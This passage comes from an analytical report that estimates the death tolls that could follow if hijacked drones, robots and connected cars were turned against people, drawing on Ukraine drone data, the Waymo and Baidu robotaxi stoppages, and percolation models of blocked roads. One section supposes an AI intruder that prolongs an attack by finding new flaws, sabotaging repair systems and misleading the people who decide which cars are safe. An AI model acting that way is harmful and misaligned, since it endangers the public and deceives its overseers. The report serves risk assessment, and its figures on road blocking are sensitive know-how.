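The best available sales figures for estimating the number of drones are quoted by Maas, Matteucci and Cooke in a book chapter on military AI and global catastrophic risk. About five million consumer drones were sold worldwide in 2020, and sales were expected to reach 9.6 million a year by 2030. Steady growth between those figures would mean about 28 million sales from 2023 to 2026, so if a drone lasts four years, 30 million is a fair estimate of the world total. The US aviation regulator's register lists somewhat more than 800,000 drones, but it omits the lightest recreational drones and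 lets a hobbyist cover several with one registration, so two million is a reasonable round number for the United States.

| Drones that each hit one person | Deaths at 11.6% risk of serious injury | Deaths at 50% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000, one in a hundred American drones | 230 | 1,000 |
| 300,000, one in a hundred worldwide | 3,500 | 15,000 |
| 30 million, every consumer drone in the world | 350,000 | 1.5 million |

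Even the first row favours the attacker, because it assumes that one American drone in a hundred is in the air at the same moment and that none of them misses. The bottom row is physically impossible, because most consumer drones are nearly always folded up in a bag, often with a flat battery, and cannot take off until somebody unpacks them. The risk figures are also too high for most of the fleet, since many consumer drones weigh less than the lightest one in the tests. Even with all these assumptions in the attacker's favour, the total is far below ten million. If one serious injury in five were fatal instead of one in ten, the bottom row would reach three million.

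A realistic death toll for the United States would be between zero and a few hundred, which at worst is a local mass-casualty event.

### Armed drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine provides the best data on what small drones do to civilians when they carry explosives. *Deadly Drones* (2025), a bulletin by the United Nations' human rights monitors in Ukraine, reports that the drones fly for about an hour, can exceed 100 km/h and work within about 30 kilometres of their operators. Most have a live camera. As aircraft they resemble good civilian drones, but most also carry a small explosive, and a human pilot usually watches the target on a screen.

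The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine (HRMMU) verified that these short-range drones killed 226 civilians in 2024 and 577 in 2025. Reuters' *UN reports jump in Ukraine civilian toll driven by drone attacks* (2026) gives 418 deaths for the first half of 2026. July had more of these deaths than any other month of the war so far, with 111 (Frontliner, *The drone sees its target*, 2026). The monthly figure then fell to 91 in August (OBOZ.UA, *Сколько мирных людей погибло в августе из-за обстрелов РФ*, 2026), 87 in September (UA.News, *Russian shelling claimed the lives of 328 people in September*, 2026) and 68 in October (*Кървав октомври 2026 г. 95% повече убити цивилни в Украйна*, 2026, a Bulgarian report on the UN's figures).

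That makes about 775 deaths in ten months, roughly a quarter of the 2,957 civilian deaths from all weapons that the mission verified in the same period. The true figures are higher because the mission counts only deaths it can confirm and has little access to occupied territory.

These numbers do not apply to a hijacked delivery drone, because the explosives cause most of the deaths. In April 2025 a single drone attack on a bus taking miners to work in Marhanets killed ten people and injured 57. An unarmed drone of that size could not do this by hitting the bus. The same UN figures for January to October 2026 include about 4,700 injured, so even these armed drones killed only about one in seven of the people they hurt. The guess that one in ten serious injuries from an unarmed drone would be fatal is therefore probably not too low.

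The figures also cannot be used to calculate how many civilians an armed drone kills on average, because nobody publishes the number flown at civilians. Most of the drones are attacking soldiers, so the civilian count reflects where armies have sent them. Ukraine's defence ministry claims that its drones killed or wounded about 302,000 Russian soldiers in the first ten months of 2026, according to Mediafax's *Bilanțul Kievului după atacurile cu drone din 2026* (2026). The ministry says it checks each strike on video, but it is one of the warring parties and no outsider has verified the total. Even if the real number is half as large, small armed drones can cause harm on the scale of a national disaster.

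HRMMU's head, Danielle Bell, said in *Civilian Casualties Soar in Ukraine in the First Half of 2026* (2026) that many people displaced from frontline areas describe feeling "hunted" while shopping for food or walking a dog. *Deadly Drones* reports that people in some areas gave up travelling by vehicle and that some villages lost their buses. People might react to hijacked, unarmed drones in much the same way, at least at first, because someone on the ground cannot easily tell whether a drone is armed.

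### The argument that drones scale

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has made the best-known case for treating small armed drones as weapons of mass destruction. He appeared in *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 short film released by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning group. The film shows fictional palm-sized drones that recognise people and kill them with a small explosive charge.

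Russell argues that weapons able to find and attack their own targets don't each need a person to operate them. A million rifles need a million soldiers to fire them, but one person can launch as many autonomous weapons as he can buy, so the number of deaths depends mainly on the number of weapons. Nuclear weapons also let a few people kill a great many, but they are hard to make and destroy the city along with its inhabitants. Drones would be cheap, and an attacker could launch any number from one to a million.

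Maas and colleagues report the physicist Anthony Aguirre's estimate of what a mass drone attack would cost. He assumes that each drone costs $100 and that half of them succeed. An attack with 100,000 casualties then needs 200,000 drones, which cost $20 million, and he doubles that to cover delivery. The $40 million total is about the price of one nuclear warhead, judging by estimates of $18 million to $53 million for each of North Korea's. Extending Aguirre's arithmetic to ten million casualties gives 20 million drones and a total cost of $4 billion, which many governments could afford.

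Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drone warfare, makes a more limited claim about swarms, which are groups of drones that communicate and adjust to one another. In the passage that Maas and colleagues quote, he argues that a swarm could be as destructive as the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombs but is unlikely to match most larger nuclear weapons. Those bombs killed at least 140,000 and 74,000 people, so on this view a swarm could cause a national disaster, but it would take many such attacks to kill ten million people.

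Maas and colleagues are more sceptical. They set the bar for a global catastrophe at one million deaths, a tenth of the figure that Bostrom and Cirkovic gave as clearly sufficient. Even so, they think armed swarms are unlikely to reach it in the near future. They doubt swarms would beat existing weapons on cost, though they concede that the difference isn't dramatic. They think very small drones would lack the power and carrying capacity to do much more than reconnaissance. Larger ones would be harder to produce in sufficient numbers, and someone would still have to get them to their targets. A terrorist group would also struggle to prepare an attack on that scale in secret.

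The war in Ukraine has made Maas and colleagues' argument about production out of date. They relied on a 2019 forecast by the defence publisher Jane's that the world would buy about 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. Jane's was presumably counting larger and more expensive aircraft, but Ukraine alone bought 1.5 million small first-person-view drones in 2024, and *Deadly Drones* puts the country's production capacity for 2025 at 4.5 million. Maas and colleagues did note that a war between well-matched states might quickly change what industry could make. The chapter is better cited today without its production figures.

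The same war gives a reason to doubt Aguirre's success rate, which the chapter does not challenge. If Ukraine used only 4.5 million drones to cause the 302,000 casualties it claims, it needed about 15 drones for each soldier killed or wounded, while Aguirre assumed two. The real number may be well above 15, because Mediafax reports that the ministry's procurement agency contracted for 300 per cent more drones in 2026 than in 2025. The comparison is rough, because many of the drones were for reconnaissance or for attacking vehicles, and soldiers who expect an attack hide and use jamming equipment, unlike people in an unprepared city. But at 15 drones per casualty, ten million casualties would take 150 million drones, and many of the victims would survive.

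So the scaling argument is stronger now than when Maas and colleagues replied to it. It makes a national disaster quite believable, but it still doesn't show that armed drones could soon cause a global catastrophe.

### Where the argument fails for civilian drones

Maas and colleagues mention that terrorists might obtain a swarm by "remote subversion of existing fleets", meaning fleets of autonomous weapons. The argument that a million drones could kill a huge number of people assumes that each has a fair chance of killing someone. This assumption fails for hijacked civilian drones, because a one-kilogram drone without a weapon has a very small chance of killing anyone. A drone carrying a parcel instead of an explosive has about the same price and range but is far less lethal.

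The step about labour is also weaker for hijacked civilian drones. A drone in the film identifies and attacks people by itself. Civilian models can hold a position, return home and in some cases follow their owner, but their makers designed that software to keep a safe distance from people. An intruder could not simply turn it into the film's targeting system, and piloting each drone separately would require the labour that autonomous weapons avoid in Russell's argument. There is a serious possibility that capable AI agents could do the piloting, but each drone's weight would still limit the harm it could do.

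Cost favours the hijacker, who doesn't have to buy the drones, and access may too. The Chinese company DJI makes well over half of the world's consumer drones, a larger share than any carmaker has of the car market, so drones are much less protected by a diversity of manufacturers than cars are. A flaw in DJI's software could let a hijacker control millions of drones. However, many consumer drones reach the internet only through the owner's phone or controller, and only while someone is using them. The estimates for cars are limited to the 7 per cent that are moving at any one time, and the share of drones in flight must be far smaller.

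Maas and colleagues note that a platform with a more powerful weapon could kill dozens or thousands of people instead of one, but that the weapon would then become the bottleneck. The same is true of a hijacked civilian drone, since an attacker who already had such a weapon would gain little from stealing a drone to carry it.

### Industrial and warehouse robots

Robots outnumber drones in some statistics, but most cannot leave the spot where they work. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in use at the end of 2024. Nearly all are mechanical arms fixed to a floor, a ceiling or a rail. They are much stronger than any humanoid robot and can kill a worker with one blow. American records of workplace deaths from 1992 to 2017 include 41 that involved robots, and most of those robots were fixed in place.

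A fixed robot can hit only people within its reach, and factories use fences and automatic cut-offs to keep people away while the arm has power. A generous estimate assumes that one arm in a hundred has somebody within reach when an intruder takes over, and that each of those arms kills one person. The worldwide toll would then be 47,000, including about 4,000 in the United States, which has roughly 400,000 of the robots. Survivors could escape by leaving the building because the arms could not follow them. An attack on this scale would require access to several manufacturers' equipment at thousands of factories, many of which keep their machines off the public internet.

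Warehouse robots can move, but usually only inside one building. Amazon said in mid-2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot. Many of its machines are low platforms that carry shelves around an area closed to most staff. Including other companies' machines, the world's warehouses and factories plausibly have about two million mobile robots. These could crush or trip people, but they need flat floors, and many navigate by markers or maps that cover only their own site.

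Robot vacuum cleaners are more common than any of these machines, with tens of millions in homes, but nobody has seriously proposed that they could kill the occupants. A count of robots is therefore even less useful for estimating deaths than a count of connected cars.

### Humanoid robots

Market researchers' estimates of humanoid robot shipments in 2025 range from about 13,000 to 16,000. Chinese companies shipped most of these robots. Even with sales growing fast, 100,000 is a generous estimate of the world total at the end of 2026.

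Manufacturers say their humanoid robots run for about two to five hours on a charge. Figure, a Californian company, gives about five hours for the model it introduced in October 2025. 1X gives about four for NEO, a household robot it began selling that month, and Unitree's small G1, one of the more common models, runs for about two. Most robots move at one to two metres a second while working, between a stroll and a slow jog. Some have run much faster in races and demonstrations, but a robot that runs well on a prepared course may still struggle with a cluttered staircase or a locked door. The G1 weighs about 35 kg, less than most adults it might attack.

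The table divides the deaths needed for each level of harm by the number of robots. It counts 100 deaths as a local mass-casualty event, 100,000 as a national disaster, and the world's 8.3 billion people as extinction. Disempowerment has no column because it has no death toll.

| Mobile robots | Local mass-casualty event | National disaster | Global catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
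| 15,000 humanoids, about one year's shipments | 1 death per 150 robots | 7 deaths per robot | 670 per robot | 550,000 per robot |
| 100,000 humanoids, a generous total for 2026 | 1 per 1,000 robots | 1 per robot | 100 per robot | 83,000 per robot |
| 2 million warehouse and factory robots | 1 per 20,000 robots | 1 per 20 robots | 5 per robot | About 4,200 per robot |

An intruder who controlled many humanoids near people could plausibly cause a local mass-casualty event. A national disaster would require each of 100,000 humanoids to kill one person, which seems unlikely. An unarmed human attacker would struggle to kill more than a few people before others stopped him, and today's humanoids are clumsier than humans. If one in ten of the 100,000 killed someone, 10,000 people would die.

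Seized robots could not kill enough people to cause a global catastrophe. Each humanoid would have to kill 100 people on a single charge, which means one every three minutes if the charge lasts five hours, or one every 72 seconds if it lasts two. It would have to do this at about walking pace while people ran away or fought back. All 100,000 humanoids would have to keep this up, including those in laboratories, in crates or waiting for repair. The warehouse robots would each have to kill only five people, but they cannot leave their warehouses to find them.

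The US benchmark of 400,000 deaths in a worldwide catastrophe leads to the same answer. If a tenth of the humanoids in the generous total were in the United States, each of those 10,000 would have to kill 40 Americans to reach it.

The estimate for humanoids will become outdated sooner than the others because it depends mostly on how many exist. If the total doubled every year from 100,000, it would pass ten million in seven years, and a global catastrophe would then require less than one death per robot. Morgan Stanley's analysts have forecast about a billion humanoids by 2050. With that many, ten million deaths would require one death per hundred robots, and extinction would require about eight deaths per robot. Turchin and Denkenberger's conditional claim about billions of autonomous robots is therefore hard to dismiss on numbers alone. An intruder would still have to control machines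 from many makers at once, and the robots would have to find people who had learned to avoid them, but their lack of weapons would no longer limit the death toll much.

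## Estimating how long an attack could last

The estimates so far are for a single burst, in which each machine does its damage and then stops. If hijacked machines could keep killing for days, those totals would be too low. The objection is that the machines would not last that long.

Hijacked machines could stop killing people within an afternoon, even if repairing them so they are safe to use again takes months. Consumer Watchdog's warning of a disruption lasting months is about the repairs, so it is not evidence of a higher death toll on the roads.

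### A simple decay model

Suppose that deaths begin at some hourly rate and that the rate then halves every h hours. Adding up the deaths over the whole attack gives:

total deaths = initial hourly rate × h ÷ 0.693

The number 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. The total is about 1.4 times the initial hourly rate if the half-life is one hour, and about 35 times that rate if the half-life is 24 hours.

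The table applies the formula to two of the seized fleets from the car estimates. It uses the higher *Kill Switch* figures, 3,000 deaths for three million vulnerable cars and 50,000 for 50 million, as the initial deaths per hour.

| Half-life of the death rate | Multiple of the initial hourly rate | Deaths, 3 million cars | Deaths, 50 million cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.4 | 4,300 | 72,000 |
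| 6 hours | 8.7 | 26,000 | 430,000 |
| 24 hours | 35 | 104,000 | 1.7 million |
| 1 week | 242 | 730,000 | 12 million |

The formula puts no limit on the number of cars, so it overstates the deaths from a long attack. Its bottom right figure is 12 million deaths, above the ten million that would make an attack by the cars of a single make a global catastrophe. At Consumer Watchdog's higher rate of one death for every 45 crashes, that would take about 540 million crashes. Only 40 million of the cars are infected, so each would have to crash 13 or 14 times. Even the one-hour half-life is slightly too long, because it implies 3.2 million crashes and only 2.8 million infected cars are on the road at the peak.

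The initial rate and the half-life therefore can't vary independently. If a fleet can kill 50,000 people before its cars are wrecked, a slower attack mostly spreads the same 50,000 deaths over more hours. Extra time adds deaths only if cars that were parked at the start join in later, or if cars can keep driving after they hit people.

If malware stayed in the 93 per cent of cars that are parked at the peak, and every owner eventually went for a drive, the death toll would be about 14 times as high. For the 50 million cars of one make, that would be 710,000 deaths. Multiplying by the generous factor of five for deliberate steering gives about 3.6 million, which is still below ten million.

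For all the world's vehicles, the same factor of 14 raises the estimate from 1.5 million deaths to about 21 million, without any steering. That would be a global catastrophe. But the intruder would have to be able to reach every vehicle, and owners would have to keep getting into their cars while hundreds of millions of others were crashing.

The length of an attack is harder to estimate when vehicles hit people and keep driving. The Nice attack lasted about five minutes and ended when police shot the driver. A driverless truck might have kept going for longer. But the pickup truck in New Orleans stopped within a few streets because it hit a construction lift, which would have stopped a driverless truck too.

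### What ends an attack

Several things would stop hijacked machines, and they take effect at very different speeds. The times in the table are estimates.

| What stops the machines | When it takes effect | What it does not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Damage from collisions | Seconds to minutes | Machines that have hit nothing solid |
| People leaving the streets | Minutes nearby, hours elsewhere | Attacks on people who have to go out |
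| Empty drone batteries | Under an hour | Drones that have not taken off |
| Makers or mobile networks cutting the connection | One hour to a day | Malware already inside the machine |
| Empty humanoid robot batteries | Two to five hours | Robots that someone recharges |
| Empty car batteries and fuel tanks | Several hours to two days | Parked cars |
| Owners disconnecting or immobilising machines | Hours to days | Machines whose owners are absent or unaware |

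Running out of energy would limit hijacked drones much more than hijacked cars. A petrol car with a full tank can travel about 600 kilometres, which is 12 hours of driving at 50 km/h, and it can idle for longer than that. Car attacks would be short-lived mainly because most hijacked cars would hit something long before they ran out of fuel.

Cutting the connection would stop an intruder who has to send each car live commands. It is hard to say how fast a carmaker could do this, but a software accident gives some idea. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. The company withdrew it after 78 minutes, according to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). By then it had affected 8.5 million devices, according to the companies involved, as cited in CRN's *CrowdStrike CEO Kurtz*. Computers that came online after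 the withdrawal were safe, but those that had already crashed stayed down until someone repaired them.

A carmaker might also need an hour or more to cut the connection, and most of the deaths in the *Kill Switch* estimate would happen in that time. Cutting the connection would mainly prevent further attacks, and would not stop malware that could already run without instructions.

Owners could act too, though Consumer Watchdog complained in 2019 that owners had no quick and safe way to disconnect a car from the internet. Leaving an ordinary car parked is enough, because it needs a driver to get onto the road. Someone might have to disconnect a self-driving car's battery or block the car in.

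People near an attack would run within seconds, and people elsewhere would leave the streets over the following hours as the news spread. Some would still go out. In April 2020, Americans drove only about 40 per cent less than a year earlier, even though most were under stay-at-home orders. Driving would probably fall further during an attack, because a crashing car is a more visible danger than a virus, but hospital staff, delivery drivers and people without food would still have to travel.

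In the war in Ukraine, small armed drones killed dozens of civilians a month in 2026, even though each drone flies only briefly and residents near the front know the danger. The attacks continue because factories keep replacing the drones. A hijacked fleet would have no such supply unless robots could build and maintain other robots.

### The San Francisco gridlock of July 2026

Robotaxis' endurance has been tested once, by accident, in San Francisco on the evening of 4 July 2026. Crowds had gathered to watch fireworks launched from the Golden Gate Bridge, which was closed to traffic. When they tried to leave, the roads through the Presidio, a large park beside the bridge, jammed, and dozens of Waymo cars got stuck, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026).

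The number of cars is uncertain. One witness told the station he saw about 20. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) reports around a dozen, while KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026) reports more than 30 in the event's only parking area. These counts may cover different places.

According to Waymo, some of the cars ran out of charge while they stood in traffic, and several cars had to be towed (KQED, *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed*, 2026). Waymo's staff and the authorities took several hours to get into the jam and clear the cars away (BGR, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, 2026).

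A robotaxi can therefore use up its charge in an evening while standing still, because its computers, sensors and air conditioning keep running. This only partly supports the objection. Most of Waymo's cars at the time were electric Jaguars with batteries of about 90 kilowatt-hours. If the equipment draws three or four kilowatts, which is a guess, a full battery would last about a day. The cars that ran flat were probably well below full when the evening began, as robotaxis often are during a busy shift. An intruder who seized a fleet would find cars at every level of charge, so the number still moving would fall steadily over the day.

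The cars also blocked one another. SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) relays a newspaper report that one disabled Waymo left a line of others waiting behind it, while human drivers slowly realized they had to go around. Sam Gebler, president of the local firefighters' union, had described the same problem at a public hearing in March, saying that "the rest turn into paperweights" if the first car in a line can't determine how to proceed.

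An intruder who had replaced the driving software might avoid that mistake, but the cars still could not get past a street full of wrecks. In a large attack on a dense city, wrecks would probably block the cars' routes within minutes, which is another reason to expect the death rate to have a short half-life.

The removal was slow even though Waymo wanted its cars back and was working with the city. Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies autonomous vehicles, told ABC7 San Francisco that the company has only "a few dozen" remote assistants, which he said isn't enough to free 100 stuck cars at once. A car that loses its connection can't get remote help. Many people in the area reported losing phone service that night, though it isn't clear whether the cars lost their connections too.

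Cars that still have charge and working software recover much faster. More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled in the blackout of December 2025, but SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports at least 63 cases (about 4 per cent) in which someone had to retrieve a car by hand. Waymo suspended its service on Saturday and resumed it on Sunday evening, according to Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025).

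### Repeated attacks

Those who take the claim seriously can reply that an intruder doesn't have to use every machine on the first day. Consumer Watchdog describes malware that spreads through a fleet over weeks or months and lies dormant until its controller activates it. Cars that were parked during the first attack might still carry the malware, and the intruder could attack again when their owners started driving again.

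Past repairs make this more credible. According to Consumer Watchdog, General Motors took until 2015 to fix flaws that university researchers had described in 2011. The Chinese research group Keen Security Lab took over a Tesla remotely in 2016 and again in 2017. A year after hacking the Jeep, the same researchers found new and more dangerous attacks on it, even though its maker had patched it. Their second demonstration needed a laptop plugged into the car, so the patch had helped, but the car was still not secure.

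Repeated attacks would still have diminishing returns. If each wave kills a fixed fraction q of the number killed by the one before, the total is the first wave's deaths divided by (1 − q). With 50,000 deaths in the first wave, the total is 125,000 if each later wave is 60 per cent as deadly as the last, and 500,000 if each is 90 per cent as deadly. Reaching ten million would require 99.5 per cent, and the intruder would run out of cars long before then. Even if owners eventually drove every infected car in the fleet, the death toll would be only about 710,000.

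A fraction as high as 90 per cent is implausible. After the first wave, everybody would know which make was dangerous, and fewer of those cars would be on the road for the second. The intruder could switch to another make, but would need another unfixed flaw, and manufacturers would be urgently searching their software for flaws.

Long gaps between attacks would help the intruder more, because people would relax and go back to driving. Such a campaign could kill thousands of people a year for several years. More than 36,000 people already die on US roads each year, a toll society has lived with for decades, and an intruder would have to sustain an extraordinary effort to double it.

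### How long repairs would take

Consumer Watchdog argues that after a mass attack it "could take months" to make sure that connected cars were safe, during which the country would struggle to move food and other necessities. The group offers no calculation, but compares the situation with the days after 11 September 2001, when American air traffic stopped while the authorities put new security in place. It also refers to "hundreds of millions" of connected cars, although it counted only about 50 million at the time. The claim is worth checking because it supports the group's case for a disconnection switch.

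The CrowdStrike failure is the best-measured comparison, and recovery was much faster. Technicians first repaired the computers by hand, and CrowdStrike introduced automated methods on 22 July, three days after the failure. By 24 July, the number of Windows computers online and running its software was more than 97 per cent of the previous week's, and by 29 July it was about 99 per cent. That is effectively normal, since the number usually varies by about 1 per cent from week to week. Delta, the hardest-hit airline, returned to normal on 25 July.

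These percentages slightly overstate the speed of the repairs because they cover all the Windows computers that ran the software, including those that never crashed. The share of crashed machines back in use was lower. Even so, most of the recovery from a failure affecting 8.5 million machines took less than a week.

Cars would probably take longer to repair than computers. If a computer restarts properly, the repair worked, but a car can start and drive normally with dormant malware still inside it. Somebody would have to check each car, or the maker would have to send out a fix that people had reason to trust. Waymo updated 3,871 cars in two weeks in June 2026 using its own update system, but a maker couldn't rely on its update system if the attack had come through it.

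A rough calculation suggests that a large carmaker could check 200,000 cars a day by hand, assuming it has 4,000 dealerships that can each check 50. At that rate, three million cars would take 15 days and 50 million would take 250. Consumer Watchdog's estimate of "months" is therefore believable for a flaw in most of a maker's cars, but too pessimistic for a flaw in a single model year.

Neither figure measures how long people would keep dying in collisions. Cars waiting for a check would be parked and couldn't hit anyone, so the harm from those months would come from lost transport.

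### An intruder that adapts

The CrowdStrike comparison is limited because that failure was an accident. The faulty file did not change after engineers found it, and nobody was trying to stop them from removing it. An AI trying to prolong the attack could look for a new flaw as soon as engineers fixed the old one, interfere with the makers' repair systems, or mislead the people deciding which cars were safe. It could also work at all hours against many companies at once, which a human team would find hard.

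An opponent like that could prolong the repairs, perhaps from weeks to a year. Drivers might stop trusting any car with a data connection, and manufacturers might have to replace parts instead of software. Turchin and Denkenberger expect that people would switch off vulnerable systems in time, but this seems too optimistic if the systems needed to do that are also under attack.

Extending the killing is much harder for an AI, because most of the things that end it are physical. Better software can't straighten a bent axle or move a wreck off the road. An AI could keep its cars from crashing for longer by driving them carefully, but a car that avoids collisions isn't hurting anyone, and each time it hits someone it risks damage. Somebody also has to plug in a car that runs low on charge, and the staff at a robotaxi depot would refuse.

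People could also use defences that don't depend on software, such as putting up concrete barriers, locking garage doors and disconnecting car batteries. These are slow to apply to millions of cars, but an intruder can't undo them remotely.

If the intruder shuts down the mobile network, warnings spread more slowly and people stay on the streets longer, but the intruder also loses its link to most of the fleet. Malware running inside each car would not need that link, but the car would then have to find people using only its own sensors and software, which most cars on the road in 2026 cannot do.

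## Counting the harm from blocked roads and lost transport

An intruder who only wants to stop cars needs much less control than one who wants to kill people with them. The cars don't have to steer, find victims or survive a collision, and the software in robotaxis already halts them when something seems wrong. Any deaths would come later and less directly, if ambulances were delayed or shops ran out of food.

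Stopped vehicles do harm by blocking roads that other vehicles need and by no longer carrying people and goods. A blocked road can harm people within minutes, but a crew can clear it. The loss of a truck fleet takes days to hurt anyone and could last for months.

### How stopped cars block a road

Vivek, Yanni and colleagues (2019), in *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles*, simulated an attack that does nothing but stop cars. The simulated drivers keep a safe distance and change lanes when this helps them and their neighbours travel at the speeds they prefer. After 100 seconds, randomly chosen cars stop and the other drivers try to get round them.

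On a three-lane road, traffic stopped completely in about 85 per cent of the runs. The share of disabled cars ranged from none to all, so many of the runs were extreme, and the figure is not the chance that a real attack would succeed. The more useful finding is that the outcome depended on the number of disabled cars per kilometre of lane and hardly at all on the amount of other traffic.

The simulated roads closed all at once, whereas an ordinary traffic jam builds up gradually behind an obstacle. Sudden closure is typical of percolation, in which obstacles scattered at random happen to form an unbroken barrier from one side of a system to the other. On a road, the barrier is a row of stopped cars, one in each lane, too close together for anyone to get between them.

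The probability of such a barrier depends on four quantities. L is the length of the road, ℓ is the number of lanes, and ρ is the number of stopped cars per kilometre in each lane. The fourth, s, is the smallest distance between the centres of two stopped cars in neighbouring lanes that still lets another car through. Vivek and colleagues set s at 14 metres, twice the space a car takes up in dense traffic. If the cars stop at random places, the probability that a given pair in neighbouring lanes is too close to pass is:

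p = (s/L) × (2 − s/L)

A barrier across ℓ lanes needs ℓ − 1 of these close pairs, so one car from each lane will form a barrier with a probability of p^(ℓ−1). Each lane holds Lρ stopped cars, which gives (Lρ)^ℓ ways to pick one car from each lane. The probability that at least one of these combinations blocks the road is therefore:

P = 1 − [1 − p^(ℓ−1)]^((Lρ)^ℓ)

If a two-lane road one kilometre long has six stopped cars in each lane, p is 0.014 × 1.986, or about 0.028, and there are 36 pairs with one car from each lane. The probability that no pair blocks the road is 0.972 to the power of 36, or 0.36, so the probability that the road is impassable is 0.64. Vivek and colleagues give it as about 60 per cent. The twelve cars are less than 5 per cent of the number that would fill the road bumper to bumper.

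A third lane makes a road much harder to block. With six stopped cars per lane, the formula gives a blockage probability of only 0.15, because three cars have to line up instead of two. Single-lane roads are the easiest to block, since one stopped car closes them.

The formula treats the combinations as independent, which is not strictly true because each car belongs to several of them. But it closely matched the simulations, and it also matched a test in which researchers treated randomly chosen cars from a US government record of real traffic as disabled.

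### The Manhattan result

Drivers can usually get around a blocked street, so a city can lose many streets and still function. To find out how many, Vivek and colleagues used the formula to randomly mark each street on a map of Manhattan as open or blocked. They then measured the size of the largest group of intersections that drivers could still reach from one another.

With up to about ten stopped cars per kilometre per lane, only small pockets of the road network were cut off. At about 13, the network split into separate pieces of similar size, and no large part of the city was still connected to the rest by road. At 20, nearly every street was impassable.

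Access to hospitals followed the same pattern. Below 10 stopped cars per kilometre per lane, an ambulance could reach a hospital from almost any intersection. Access fell sharply once the network split, and above 30 only the intersections where hospitals were located still had access.

This result weakens one of the main limits on a seized fleet, because stopping Manhattan's traffic might require cars from only one maker, while killing millions of people would require cars from nearly every maker. The four largest makers each account for about a tenth of the vehicles registered in New York State. Vivek and colleagues estimate that stopping all of one maker's cars at rush hour would have a more than 40 per cent chance of splitting the city's road network. For two makers, the chance is more than 95 per cent.

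Those figures assume that an intruder can reach every car of the make, including those with no data connection. If only half are reachable, the stopped cars make up about 5 per cent of the traffic, and the researchers put the chance of a citywide split below 10 per cent. At times of day when traffic is moderate, an intruder would have to stop about 30 per cent of all vehicles to reach the same density of stopped vehicles.

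### Clearing the cars

The simulation covers only the immediate aftermath, and its most important omission is any clearing of the road. It leaves out tow trucks, drivers who coast to the kerb as the engine dies, and people who get out to push. It also leaves out ambulances driving on the pavement and patients walking the last few streets to a hospital.

The formula suggests that crews could clear the road quickly. On the two-lane road with twelve stopped cars, the expected number of blocking pairs is 36 × 0.028, or about one, and moving a single car would usually reopen a lane. At Manhattan's critical density, the same road has 26 stopped cars and between four and five blocking pairs, so a crew would have to move at most five cars. Police with a heavy vehicle could do that in well under an hour once they got there. The same blockages would delay their arrival, but they could work inwards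 from the edge of the jam.

Other omissions make the simulation too optimistic. The Manhattan map counts a street as open if a car can squeeze through, even though a queue would soon form at the gap. In a separate simulation of a street grid, Vivek and colleagues found that traffic slowed well before the network split. In one Manhattan run, 2,500 stopped cars left the city as a whole connected but closed more than 70 per cent of the roads in the neighbourhood just south of Central Park. Many people would also abandon cars that had not been hacked, adding more obstacles.

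The model plausibly describes the first hour or two of an attack, but it gives no reason to expect that Manhattan would still be at a standstill the next day.

### Wuhan and San Francisco

Baidu's robotaxis in Wuhan began stopping at 20:57 on 31 March 2026, according to the police report in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026). Some stopped in fast lanes or in the middle of elevated expressways. The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) gives the size of Baidu's fleet in the city as only "hundreds", so the 100 or more cars that stopped may have been a large share of it. Some passengers reportedly spent nearly two hours in their cars.

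Police reported no injuries, although Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) mentions minor collisions. iFeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese commentary published 100 days later, describes several rear-end crashes by drivers who could not avoid the stopped cars. Thousands of cars stopping at once on fast roads would cause many more such crashes, and the *Kill Switch* estimates already include them.

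The police blamed a system failure without saying what had failed. According to iFeng, the cars had lost contact with the company's servers and responded as designed, by stopping where they were. If that is right, an intruder could cause a similar stoppage by breaking that connection, without controlling any car. A draft Chinese national standard completed in June 2026 would require cars to use their own software to handle a lost connection.

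One hundred cars are far too few for percolation in a city the size of Wuhan. They caused ordinary jams, which were bad because elevated roads have few exits. The lasting effect was the loss of the service, which Baidu suspended on 1 April. Most of the cars were still parked under covers 100 days later. Wuhan could manage without robotaxis, so nobody had to hurry to bring them back. A country that had lost the trucks that deliver its food would put them back on the road much sooner, and would accept more risk in doing so.

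San Francisco's power cut of 20 December 2025 is better documented because Waymo (2026) had to answer questions from the state regulator. It reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., so SFCTA's figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis appears to be a count of stops rather than cars.

Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to a company statement quoted by Stanford CIS. But some cars first asked a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. Starting at about 5 p.m., there were far more of these requests than usual, and cars waited at intersections for an answer. Waymo suspended its service about an hour later.

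Waymo says that the number of dead traffic lights was a primary cause of the gridlock (*Autonomously navigating the real world*, 2025). It has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because nearly a third of the city had lost power, and 829 cars are not many for a city of 800,000 people. Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

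SFCTA reports that even in this small fleet, at least three Waymo cars got in the way of emergency crews. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. Carnegie Mellon researcher Phil Koopman asked in Fortune (2025) what would have happened in an earthquake, with thousands of robotaxis blocking the road. Stopped cars do the most harm when people already need rescuing, so a stoppage would do more harm if an intruder combined it with another attack.

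### Deaths from delayed ambulances

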